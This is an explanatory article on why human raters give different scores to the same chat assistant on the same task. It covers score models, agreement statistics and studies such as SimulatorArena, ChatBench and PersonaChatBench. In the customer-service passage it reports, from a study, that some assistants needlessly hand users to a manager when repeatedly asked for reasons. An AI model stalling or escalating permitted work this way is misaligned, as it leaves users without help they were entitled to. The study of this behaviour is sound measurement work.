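# Rater variance in human evaluation of chat assistants: why the same assistant on the same task receives different scores

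## How a user's rating is made and how disagreement is measured

Human evaluation means judging a chat assistant by scores from people, called raters. A chat assistant here is a conversational program built on a large language model. Some raters have just used the assistant, and others only read its answers. Developers average the scores to compare assistants, and researchers use them to check cheaper substitutes for human raters, such as language models that grade other models' answers.

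Two people who use the same assistant for the same task often score it differently. This spread in scores is called rater variance. It comes partly from people's habits with a rating scale, partly from their taste, and partly from differences between their conversations. Separating these sources requires a statistical model of the score, enough ratings of the right kind, and a careful choice of which agreement measure to report.

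### From a task to a number

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid online workers and nine language models. Much happens in their procedure before a worker gives a score. A worker who wants mathematics tutoring picks a problem from a bank of 1,000 and may write down some first steps. A worker who wants help with a document picks or brings a topic for a letter, blog post or piece of creative writing, then answers at least six preparatory questions about it. Even when two workers choose the same topic for a letter, one may already know what it must contain while the other has only a vague idea and hopes the assistant will supply the rest.

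Users diverge further once they start typing. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a difference in the first message can affect the replies all the way to the last, and these conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average. Even identical messages can get different answers, because assistants usually generate text partly at random.

The user then judges the conversation, and the same ending can satisfy one person and annoy another. People also differ in how readily they approve of things in general. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that users with more agreeable personalities tend to rate their own conversations higher.

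The last step is choosing a number. Dou and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 with a written description for each pair of points, such as average for 5–6, good for 7–8 and very good for 9–10. The description of "good" doesn't distinguish a 7 from an 8, so two workers with exactly the same opinion can give scores a point apart.

### Who rates, and in what form

A participant rating comes from the user who held the conversation, and a third-party rating comes from someone who only reads it. Third-party ratings remove one source of variation because every rater reads the same text, but these raters have to guess what the user wanted. Researchers try to address this by asking them to judge the conversation as the user would. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for instance, three outside annotators rated each dialogue as if they were its users, and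 the dialogue's score was the average of their ratings.

The instruction does not remove all disagreement between users and outside annotators. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examines 33 dialogues in which their satisfaction ratings differed by at least two points. The main reason was that users and annotators differed in their patience with long or short replies. In some dialogues the annotators also missed what had displeased the user, such as an impolite or out-of-date answer. These dialogues are the worst cases, so they don't show how common large gaps are. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) covers a whole set of conversations from the Alexa Prize, a contest for conversational bots, and compares users' own ratings with an expert's. The expert rated 56 per cent of the conversations 1 or 2 out of 5, while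 users rated only 40 per cent that low.

Raters can also choose between responses instead of scoring them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants made choices and also scored four models in each of four domains from 0 to 100. Choices are not affected by severity, which is a rater's steady tendency to score lower (or higher) than others across everything rated. Someone who marks everything two points down will still pick the same winner. However, a choice between two poor answers looks just like a choice between two excellent ones. Choices also still reflect taste. If one user wants short answers and another wants thorough ones, they will pick opposite winners however carefully they choose. Consistent with this, *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* found that when outside annotators consulted and revised their work,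 their scores moved closer to the users' scores, but their preferences between dialogues hardly moved closer to the users' preferences.

### A model of the score

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the item, the rater and every combination of these. For chat assistants the items are tasks, and the split needs one more term, because each user produces a conversation of their own. The score that rater *r* gives assistant *a* on task *t* after conversation *c* is then

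$$y_{atrc} = \mu + A_a + T_t + S_r + (AT)_{at} + (AR)_{ar} + (TR)_{tr} + (ATR)_{atr} + C_c + \varepsilon$$

The right-hand column below gives invented values for one user, whose score comes to 6.

| Term | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Overall mean across assistants, tasks and raters | 7.0 |
| $A$ | How much better or worse than average this assistant is | +0.8 |
| $T$ | How much this task raises or lowers scores for every assistant | −0.5 |
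| $S$ | Rater severity, negative for a strict rater | −1.0 |
| $AT$ | This assistant's particular strength or weakness on this task | +0.2 |
| $AR$ | Rater-by-assistant interaction: this rater's liking or dislike for this assistant in particular | −0.6 |
| $TR$ | This rater's leniency or strictness on this kind of task | +0.3 |
| $ATR$ | Whatever is peculiar to this rater with this assistant on this task | −0.1 |
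| $C$ | How well this one conversation happened to go | +0.4 |
| $\varepsilon$ | Residual: slips, mood, rounding to a whole number | −0.5 |

With the assistant and the task fixed, $\mu$, $A$, $T$ and $AT$ are the same for everybody. Everything else is rater variance. If the terms are independent of one another, their variances add:

$$\text{rater variance} = \sigma^2_{S} + \sigma^2_{AR} + \sigma^2_{TR} + \sigma^2_{ATR} + \sigma^2_{C} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$$

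The same total rater variance can come from different sources. If nearly all of it comes from severity, users agree about which assistant is better and differ only in how high they score. If nearly all of it comes from the rater-by-assistant interaction, users disagree about which assistant is better, and no single ranking will suit everyone, however many users are sampled.

The model treats the scale as a ruler, so that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. That is convenient and probably false. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, argue for Rasch measurement, a method from psychometrics that treats scores as ordered categories and still separates the qualities of the thing rated from the habits of the rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this family to ratings of summaries:

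$$\log \frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a summary the higher of two neighbouring marks. These log-odds rise with the summary's quality $\theta_i$ and fall with the rater's severity $\rho_r$ (here positive for a strict rater), the strictness of the dimension rated $\delta_d$, and the difficulty $\tau_c$ of that particular step on the scale. If one rater is one unit stricter than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving the higher mark are 37 per cent as large. The steps $\tau_c$ are the same for all raters in a fit, so a rater who merely avoids the ends of the scale shows poor fit rather than high severity.

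### What one rating per conversation leaves unknown

The user in the table gave a 6 where the typical user of that assistant on that task would give 7.5. A researcher who sees only the 6 cannot recover the other figures in the column. The score could have come from a rater who is 1.5 points too strict or from an ordinary rater who had a bad conversation. Recruiting a thousand more users who each hold one conversation and give one score would give a precise estimate of the total spread, but it would not show how much each source contributes.

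To divide it, a study has to repeat some elements while varying others.

| Design | What it isolates | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each user holds one conversation and scores it once | Nothing beyond the total spread | Severity, taste, conversation, noise |
| Each user tries several assistants, one conversation with each | Severity | Taste, conversation, noise |
| Each user holds several conversations with each assistant | Severity, and taste for an assistant | Conversation, noise |
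| Several readers score each conversation, and each reads many | The readers' severity, and what they agree on about a conversation | A reader's own reaction to that conversation, noise |
| The same rater scores the same conversation twice | Noise | Severity, taste, conversation |

In the last design, a rater who remembers the first score may repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

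*PRISM-X* had 16 scores from each participant, enough to estimate each person's baseline. Its published statistical model has no term for a participant's preference for one assistant over another, so disagreement from such preferences goes into the residual. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 participants each rated about 17 short case descriptions. Differences in baseline strictness accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variance left after accounting for the experimental conditions. The analysis leaves out individual taste because each participant saw too few texts of each kind to estimate it.

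Raters who differ little in severity can still disagree about individual responses. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) used human raters to score code written by language models. The variance between raters' baselines was 0.0014, which the paper interprets as a high level of consistency among the raters. But this shows only that their average scores were almost equal. Disagreement about individual programs is included in the error variance, which was 2.80, two thousand times larger.

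Researchers often correct for severity by rescaling each person's scores to a common average and spread. Dou and colleagues did this before comparing human with automatic ratings, but for workers with only one or two conversations they had to pool the scores and rescale them as a group. A user who happened to get three weak assistants will also look severe, and rescaling then removes a real difference.

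### Measures of agreement

Suppose that rater A scores four assistants 9, 8, 7 and 6, and rater B scores the same four 7, 6, 5 and 4. B is two points stricter but puts the assistants in the same order with the same gaps. Whether the two raters agree depends on the measure, because their scores correlate perfectly but never match exactly.

Exact agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same score, which is zero for A and B. It treats scores of 7 and 8 as no closer than scores of 1 and 10, and James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that it does not correct for matches that arise by chance. Dou and colleagues also report the share of pairs more than one point apart, which makes sense on a scale where 7 and 8 have the same description. For A and B this share is 100 per cent. This measure also does not account for chance, and it cannot distinguish a strict rater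 from a dissatisfied one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that two raters would reach if each handed out their usual mix of labels at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two raters each mark 90 per cent of conversations "satisfactory", they would be expected to agree on 82 per cent by chance. An observed agreement of 86 per cent therefore gives a kappa of only 0.22. For A and B, chance agreement is one in eight and observed agreement is zero, so kappa is −0.14. Plain kappa works for only two raters and does not account for how far apart their scores are. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With penalties proportional to the square of the distance between scores, weighted kappa for A and B is 0.38.

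Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between scores. With squared differences, A and B have an observed disagreement of 4 and an expected disagreement of 5.14, which gives an alpha of 0.22. The version for ordered categories gives 0.21. Differences in severity therefore lower alpha, but a low value does not show whether severity, taste or carelessness caused it.

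The correlation is 1 in this example. Correlation ignores any constant offset between two raters and any stretching of the scale, so a rater who scored the four assistants 9, 7, 5 and 3 would also correlate perfectly with A.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, connects most directly to the score model, because it is a share of variance. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out its variants. For one rater at a time, two of them matter here:

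$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The noise term includes individual taste and everything else except the assistants' overall quality and the raters' severity. Researchers estimate these components from three mean squares, each a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent deviations. The four assistants average 8, 7, 6 and 5 across the two raters, giving a mean square of 3.33. The raters average 7.5 and 5.5, giving a mean square of 8. Differences between assistants and between raters account for all the variation in the scores, so the error mean square is 0. With *n* = 4 assistants and *k* = 2 raters, the variance between assistants is (3.33 − 0)/2 = 1.67 and the severity variance is (8 − 0)/4 = 2. The ICC for consistency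 is 1.67/1.67 = 1, and ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 1.67/3.67, or about 0.45. Absolute agreement for the mean of both raters, ICC(2,2), is 0.625, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula for averaged ratings.

Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both versions whenever they differ, because the gap indicates systematic differences between raters. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* says that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest by average rating, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. A company that wants the best of four assistants can use rater B's scores. But if it releases only assistants that score at least 7, rater A passes three of the four and rater B passes one.

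Differences in severity can distort even a ranking unless the same raters score all the assistants. If A had tried only the third assistant and B only the first, both would have given a 7 and the two assistants would look equal, although each rater would have scored the first assistant two points higher than the third if they had tried both.

These coefficients are easy to misread. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers score 200 transcripts of people recommending films to one another, with about five raters per transcript. For the accuracy of the recommendations, a model without a rater term gave an ICC of exactly 0.00, a model with a rater term gave a single-rater reliability of 0.30, and ordinal alpha was 0.28. The paper concludes that severity had hidden a real signal, and that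 alpha and the second model both discount severity. But the example of A and B shows that alpha does not discount it. The second model does not either, because the denominator of its reliability formula includes the variance between raters, which the simpler model includes in its residual. The two models should therefore have given similar figures. The simpler model gave exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities rated, which looks more like a failure of the fitting procedure than a finding about raters.

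Measures of agreement cannot detect an error that all the raters share. If every rater is impressed by length, they will agree well and still overrate long-winded assistants.

### When the assistants are nearly equal

Every ICC has the variance between assistants in its numerator, so reliability falls when that variance shrinks, even if the raters don't change. It reaches zero when the assistants are equally good. Two raters who score four closely matched assistants 8, 8, 9, 9 and 8, 9, 8, 9 never differ by more than a point. The measures for this pair are almost the reverse of those for the earlier pair.

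| Measure | A and B: same order, two points apart | Close competitors: never more than a point apart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% |
| More than one point apart | 100% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.45 | 0 |

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, traced this effect in the review of research grants. An earlier study of 25 funded proposals had found a reliability of zero, and others had cited it as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues took two sets of proposals that covered the full range of quality, 72 from one agency and 2,076 from another, and found single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.34. When they kept less than about the top 70 per cent of proposals by score,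 the estimate dropped to zero in both sets, although the reviewers and their scores had not changed. The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they ranked the proposals by the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which narrows the spread of the averages. They also warn that with only two or three raters per item, the usual estimation methods can return exactly zero when the true value is above it.

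The verbal label for a reliability figure depends on the rule of thumb used. In the larger set, the reliability of the average of three reviewers was 0.61. Erosheva and colleagues call this good, using a rule that starts "good" at 0.60. Under the rule Müller and colleagues use, 0.61 is moderate and "good" starts above 0.75.

When most AI systems do well, a reliability coefficient can be low because their scores differ so little. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 for one quality, safety calibration, and attributes it to near-ceiling scores for all the models, not to disagreement among the raters. In *SimulatorArena*, the nine assistants' average scores ranged from 5.61 to 8.41 in mathematics tutoring, but seven of the nine fell between 8.45 and 8.82 in document writing. Those seven differed by less than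 0.4 points, and users had no guidance for choosing between 7 and 8 on the scale. A reliability coefficient computed over the seven would be low even if the users had very similar standards.

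## Same assistant, same task, separate conversations

The simplest way to see rater variance is to compare the scores of two people who took the same task to the same assistant. *SimulatorArena* contains such pairs because workers chose their own mathematics problem or writing topic and the researchers randomly assigned the assistant, so two workers occasionally chose the same task and got the same assistant.

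Dou and colleagues collected 450 tutoring conversations from 66 workers and 459 document-writing conversations from 75 workers; some workers did both tasks. The nine assistants were models from 2024 or shortly before, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much weaker Phi-3 models. Workers who wrote documents scored both the finished text and the conversation.

| What the two users scored | Pairs | Scores differ | Scores differ by more than one point |
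|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing: the conversation | 186 | 78.5% | 41.9% |
| Document writing: the finished document | 186 | 74.2% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics tutoring: the conversation | 34 | 85.3% | 55.9% |

The last column is more meaningful than the one before it, because scores one point apart can fall under the same written description on this scale, but scores two points apart never do. The tutoring pairs also differed on a more objective measure, which was whether the user ended with the right answer to the problem. In 35.3 per cent of these pairs, one user did and the other did not.

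Careless workers probably don't explain much of this. Dou and colleagues admitted only people with at least 1,000 completed jobs and a 98 per cent approval rate, paid them about $20 an hour, and discarded the work of the roughly 6 per cent who fell short. This screened pool, drawn from three English-speaking countries, may well vary less than the general public.

### What the pair figures imply

If each score in document writing is treated as a draw from a bell curve, rounded to a whole number, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points would put two users more than one point apart 41.9 per cent of the time, as observed. With that spread, 79 per cent of pairs would give different scores, close to the observed 78.5. The same calculation for tutoring gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. On average, two users of the same assistant on the same task would therefore differ by about a point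 and a half in document writing and two points in tutoring. By comparison, the average scores of the seven closely matched assistants in document writing all lay within 0.4 points of one another.

Dou and colleagues conclude that user experiences are diverse and that simulations should model users individually. The first conclusion is well supported, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the users, because the paper has no baseline for pairs who worked on the same topic with different assistants. If those pairs disagree just as often, using the same assistant does not bring two users' scores closer together.

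The published averages allow a rough guess at the missing figure. Adding the spread between assistants to the spread between users raises the share of tutoring pairs more than one point apart from 56 to about 61 per cent. In document writing, the share rises from 42 to about 51 per cent, but the two Phi-3 models account for nearly all of the increase. Among the other seven assistants the estimate stays at 42 per cent, so whether two users had the same assistant apparently made almost no difference. This guess assumes that users' scores vary equally around every assistant's average, which may be wrong for models as erratic as Phi-3.

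Even a proper baseline such as this would not show how much of the variance in scores comes from the user, because nobody in the study repeated a task with the same assistant.

A baseline is easier to work out for right and wrong answers. About 66 per cent of the tutoring conversations that Dou and colleagues analysed ended in a correct answer, so if two users were drawn at random, regardless of problem or assistant, only one of them would reach a correct answer about 45 per cent of the time. This happened in 35 per cent of the matched pairs. Sharing a problem and an assistant seems to make outcomes somewhat more alike, though much less than one might expect.

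### How far to trust the pairs

The 55.9 per cent in the table is 19 of only 34 pairs, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. The document figure of 41.9 per cent is more precise, with a range of about 35 to 49 per cent.

Both ranges are too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent. Workers held six or seven conversations per task on average, so one unusually strict worker can appear in several pairs. Pairs can also share a conversation, since three workers with the same topic and assistant make three pairs from three conversations, and four workers make six pairs from four.

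The document-writing tasks were also less closely matched than the tutoring tasks, in which both users in a pair had the same problem, word for word. Two users who chose the same topic for a letter answered the preparatory questions differently and wanted different letters, one of which may have been harder to write. GPT-4o mini also updated the document after every turn, whichever of the nine assistants the user was talking to, which probably narrowed the differences between the assistants' scores for finished documents.

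The upper limit of the scale, by contrast, probably makes the disagreement figures for document writing too low. Most assistants averaged around 8.5 out of 10 on those tasks, so a delighted user could give a score only about 1.5 points higher than a contented one. This limit may also be why the tutoring pairs disagree more even though their tasks were more alike.

### How two conversations come apart

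An example from *SimulatorArena* shows how quickly two conversations on the same task diverge. GPT-4 Turbo tutors a real person in one and a language model playing a student in the other. The problem in both is to find how many ordered pairs of positive integers have a harmonic mean of 20.

The simulated student opens by stating the formula and asking for help with the algebra. The tutor mistakenly gives the equation $(x-5)(y-5)=25$ instead of $(x-10)(y-10)=100$. The student uses it to derive three wrong pairs, then thanks the tutor warmly and leaves. The real person opens by asking what a harmonic mean is. A few messages later they ask what "reciprocal" means here, then guess 5 and 15. The tutor checks the guess, rejects it and starts trying numbers, which leads to two correct pairs. The person then objects that two different variables can't both be 20. After nine messages they have understood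 something true but still have no final count.

A rater could defend ranking either of these conversations higher. The tutor's mistake came up only because the first student knew enough to ask for algebra.

Real people differ in the same way when the question is fixed. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid workers to answer 396 multiple-choice questions by chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement and came from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The dataset has 7,336 of these conversations. The workers did not rate the assistant, so the data show how well people answered with its help, which is only one factor in a rating.

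When developers run such a test on a model alone, they paste in the question and record the answer. Only 34 per cent of the conversations followed that pattern, with the user restating the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. The study's interface blocked copying and pasting, which must have increased rewording, but people who bring their own question also have to word it themselves.

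GPT-4o on its own answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts, yet more than 300 conversations about those questions ended with the user submitting a wrong answer. In only 36 per cent of these conversations did the model give the correct answer, which the user then failed to use. It gave no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong one in 21 per cent. In 69 per cent of the same conversations, the user's first real message did not closely rephrase the question, and users often left out a number or condition that the problem needed. This is consistent with rewording causing the errors, but proving it would require a comparison with conversations that ended with a correct answer.

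Users can also get better answers from a model than it gives alone. Some users reached the right answer on questions the model alone almost always got wrong, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had given them that answer.

Chang and colleagues don't report how often two users of the same assistant split on the same question, with one right and the other wrong, but their averages set an upper limit. If a share $p$ of users gets a question right, two users split with probability $2p(1-p)$. Users who took high-school mathematics questions straight to GPT-4o were right 70 per cent of the time, so pairs of them split at most 42 per cent of the time on average. For elementary questions, with 92 per cent right, the limit is 15 per cent. The more the questions varied in difficulty, the further the true rates fall below these limits.

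The model's own accuracy on a question poorly predicted its users' accuracy. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, when it should have been around 0.9 if users had merely passed the questions on. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 9 points when people used them, and by 5 when people had first tried the question themselves. This lowers reliability because the conversations add variation between users and shrink the difference between assistants.

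### Changing only the user

People differ in many ways at once, so studies of real users can't easily show which differences matter. Simulated users offer more control. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on 806 tasks, giving each task to several simulated users with different written personas. In five of the six subject areas, every persona continued from the same opening question and the same saved first reply, so the conversations differed only after that point. Programs and grading models then scored the outcome from 0 to 100.

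Across the 20 models, the average gap between the best-served and worst-served kinds of user was 9.0 points in customer service, 8.1 in coding, 7.0 in health, 3.1 in finance and 1.6 in mathematics.

In health consultations, the main difference was how much the user volunteered. All 20 models scored higher with informed, forthcoming patients than with private, hurried ones, and obtained far more of their medical history. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90 with the informed patient, who offered examination findings, blood results and a scan, and 55 with the other, who never mentioned them.

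In coding tasks, what users asked for after the first solution affected whether the code was correct. When one persona asked the model to tidy up a program, the model introduced a bug. On a different task, the same persona challenged the reasoning behind a solution, which exposed an error that the model then fixed.

In customer service, much of the difference came from how the conversation ended. Some users left before the assistant had finished the necessary steps, and some assistants, when repeatedly asked for reasons, needlessly handed the user to a manager. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7 per cent of 132 tasks for self-doubting customers and 72.0 per cent of the same tasks for customers who wanted reasons. That gap is too wide to be a sampling accident, but Deng and colleagues picked it out as one of the largest, so it is not typical of a persona's effect.

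The study also shows why a good outcome doesn't always earn a good rating. Self-doubting customers had the highest task success of any customer persona, averaged over the models, but the lowest score for having their expressed needs met, 37 out of 100. They wanted the assistant to check a fact they were worried about, and an assistant could complete the task without doing so.

Each of these personas combines several traits, so the gaps can't be attributed to any single trait. A larger concern is that the users are simulated. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) compares two assistants using simulated users trained on different collections of conversations, and the choice of collection affected how successful each assistant appeared and which one did better. The mechanisms in *PersonaChatBench* are believable because anyone can follow them in the transcripts,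 but real customers might produce larger or smaller gaps.

### The part played by chance

Even identical users would not have identical conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measures this variation by running the same task ten times. A simulated user reveals each instruction in pieces, at most one per turn, as someone might who remembers requirements one at a time. Across 15 models, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores for the same instruction averaged about 50 points out of 100, more than double the gap when the model received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces were put into a single message, performance returned to about 95 per cent of the original level, so gradual disclosure lowered performance much more than the changed wording did.

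These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. The set-up is also harsher than ordinary use, since few people give their requirements one piece at a time. Still, a small difference in habit, such as whether someone explains everything at the start, can determine how much the result depends on chance. Someone who writes one full message gets roughly what the assistant can do, while someone who adds details as they think of them may get a similar result or a far worse one.

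*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates chance from the effect of changing the user. One language model plays the user and argues with another about a contested topic, and a third judges which position the second one takes. The verdict matched 79 per cent of the time when the same model played the user again with the same instructions, and about 73 per cent of the time when a different model did. About 21 of the 27 points of disagreement would therefore have occurred without changing the user. People surely differ more than language models given the same persona, so changing the user should account for a larger share of the disagreement with human users. Even so, some of the apparent disagreement between users in any set of pairs is only variation between runs.

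The size of that part in *SimulatorArena* depends partly on the assistants' temperature setting. *SimulatorArena* lists a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, but lists it alongside the settings for the simulations, so it is unclear whether it also applied to the conversations with people. If it did, chance would have entered those conversations mostly through what the users typed.

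### Identical messages, different accounts

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on stored facts about the user or on earlier activity, so the same message may get different kinds of answers. *SimulatorArena* largely excludes this source of variation because its workers used an interface built for the study, and nothing from their own accounts could shape the replies.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in and paste in the same 13 prompts. They also sent the prompts to the same models through an API, which gave the models no information about the user. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the answers to all nine varied more among logged-in users than through the API. When the prompt asked for five companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the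 API answers and 35 per cent of the answers to logged-in users.

Besides the user's history, the two settings differ in the standing instructions that a consumer app gives the model, which may change the answers for everybody. The researchers asked participants to start a new chat for each question, but four of the 32 usable transcripts they checked contained earlier conversation. Half the people who began the survey dropped out, often because they did not want to log in, so those who stayed may have had more history for the assistant to use.

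In a second experiment, Wang, Ho and Koyejo again used the programming interface but placed an invented user profile before each question. The recommendations then varied about as much as those the real users had received, and often more. Information about the user can therefore produce this variation by itself, though the apps may also contribute.

The effect also appeared on questions with correct answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini 514 MMLU questions, each preceded by an unrelated conversation from a public collection. On 23 per cent of the questions, at least one of ten such histories led to an answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without any history. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figure was 25 per cent. Part of this is chance, since ten more attempts without a history would also produce some new answers. But Gemini's total scores with a history or a profile were lower than any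 of its scores without one, which chance would not explain.

Users may want varied answers when they ask for a recommendation. Two people who receive different restaurant suggestions and love them would give the same high score. Personalisation can therefore reduce the variation in ratings even as it makes conversations differ more. The study collected no ratings that would show whether this is the more common result.

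### Giving simulated users real habits

If conversational habits affect how an assistant performs, simulated users should better represent people when they copy those habits. Dou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play the user with each of the nine assistants and score the resulting conversations. They then sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or with each of three document types, and correlated the simulated scores with the human ones.

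Simulated users given only the task were unconvincing. In tutoring, they wrote about 90 words per message, while real users wrote 16. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o read each real conversation and describe what the user knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification and how they responded to corrections.

| What the simulated user was given | Correlation with human scores, tutoring | Correlation with human scores, document writing |
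|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Plus a range for message length | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Plus the person's knowledge or preferences | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Plus writing style | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Plus interaction style | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Plus knowledge or preferences and both styles | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Spelling, grammar and vocabulary made little difference. Interaction style made the most difference in tutoring, where it raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77. This agrees with other evidence that what users ask for and reveal matters more than how well they write. However, the full profile did worse than interaction style alone in tutoring, and in document writing it did no better than simply telling the simulated user how long its messages should be. With only 27 groups, some of these differences are probably noise. Dou and colleagues found the tutoring gain statistically significant, but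 they compared the plain version with the best of about ten variants, and choosing the best variant this way usually overstates the gain somewhat.

The experiment is indirect evidence about why real users disagree. No real person changed their habits, and one model scored every simulated conversation, so differences in raters' standards could not affect the results. The profiles also came from the same conversations whose scores the simulation was meant to match. A student who keeps asking for clarification may do so by habit, or may have had a confusing tutor. In the second case, the profile already reflects how good the tutor was, which would raise the correlation even if habits had no effect. The profiles also did little to predict individual experiences, since the same correlation reached at most 0.38 for single conversations.

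### Is it the conversation or the person?

These mechanisms all make the conversations differ, even if users have the same standards. There is evidence that standards differ too, or at least that something about the user carries over from one task to the next. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 6,474 ratings that 90 Chinese users, many of them students, gave to individual replies while planning trips, meals, gifts or courses of study. The researchers tried to predict each rating without using any of that user's scores for the same kind of task.

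Reusing the score that a person had given to a similar moment in another kind of task produced a correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings. The best language model given only the conversation reached 0.21. The same model did best, at 0.36, when it was also given a summary of what the user had liked and disliked before. The model was small, and a stronger one might have predicted the ratings better from the conversation alone.

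A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it does not show what carries over between conversations. Some users may be strict or want longer answers than others do. Some may also ask in a way that reliably gets them worse replies, in which case their low scores are fair. Each person in the study rated only their own conversations, so the ratings cannot show whether a low score came from a harsh judge or from an unlucky or unclear user. Telling these apart requires several people to score the same text.

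## When raters judge the same text

When several raters read the same text, their scores can't differ because they saw different conversations. If they choose between two texts instead of scoring each one, differences in how harshly they score can't affect the result either. Any remaining disagreement must come from what they value, what they notice, or how consistently they judge.

### Why readers prefer different answers

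In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this remaining disagreement in two collections of paired answers, mostly to requests that real users had sent to chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, marking a strong preference, a slight preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one.

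A pair counted as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

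The 39 per cent figure includes every pair on which at least one of the four raters dissented, so it is higher than the rate at which two raters would disagree. If each rater independently went against the usual choice 12 per cent of the time, four raters would split on about 40 per cent of pairs, but two raters on only 21 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection to find out why people disagreed, and grouped the reasons into ten categories in four classes. A pair can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

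| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
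| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified request, the user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and either could be what the user meant. In a typical dispute about style, one assistant took 356 words to discuss whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and another took 53. In the refusals class, one assistant listed acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, while the other objected to the whole idea. Errors cause disagreement when some readers miss them or think they matter less than others do. One answer to a question about number theory mistakenly recommended a method for finding prime numbers.

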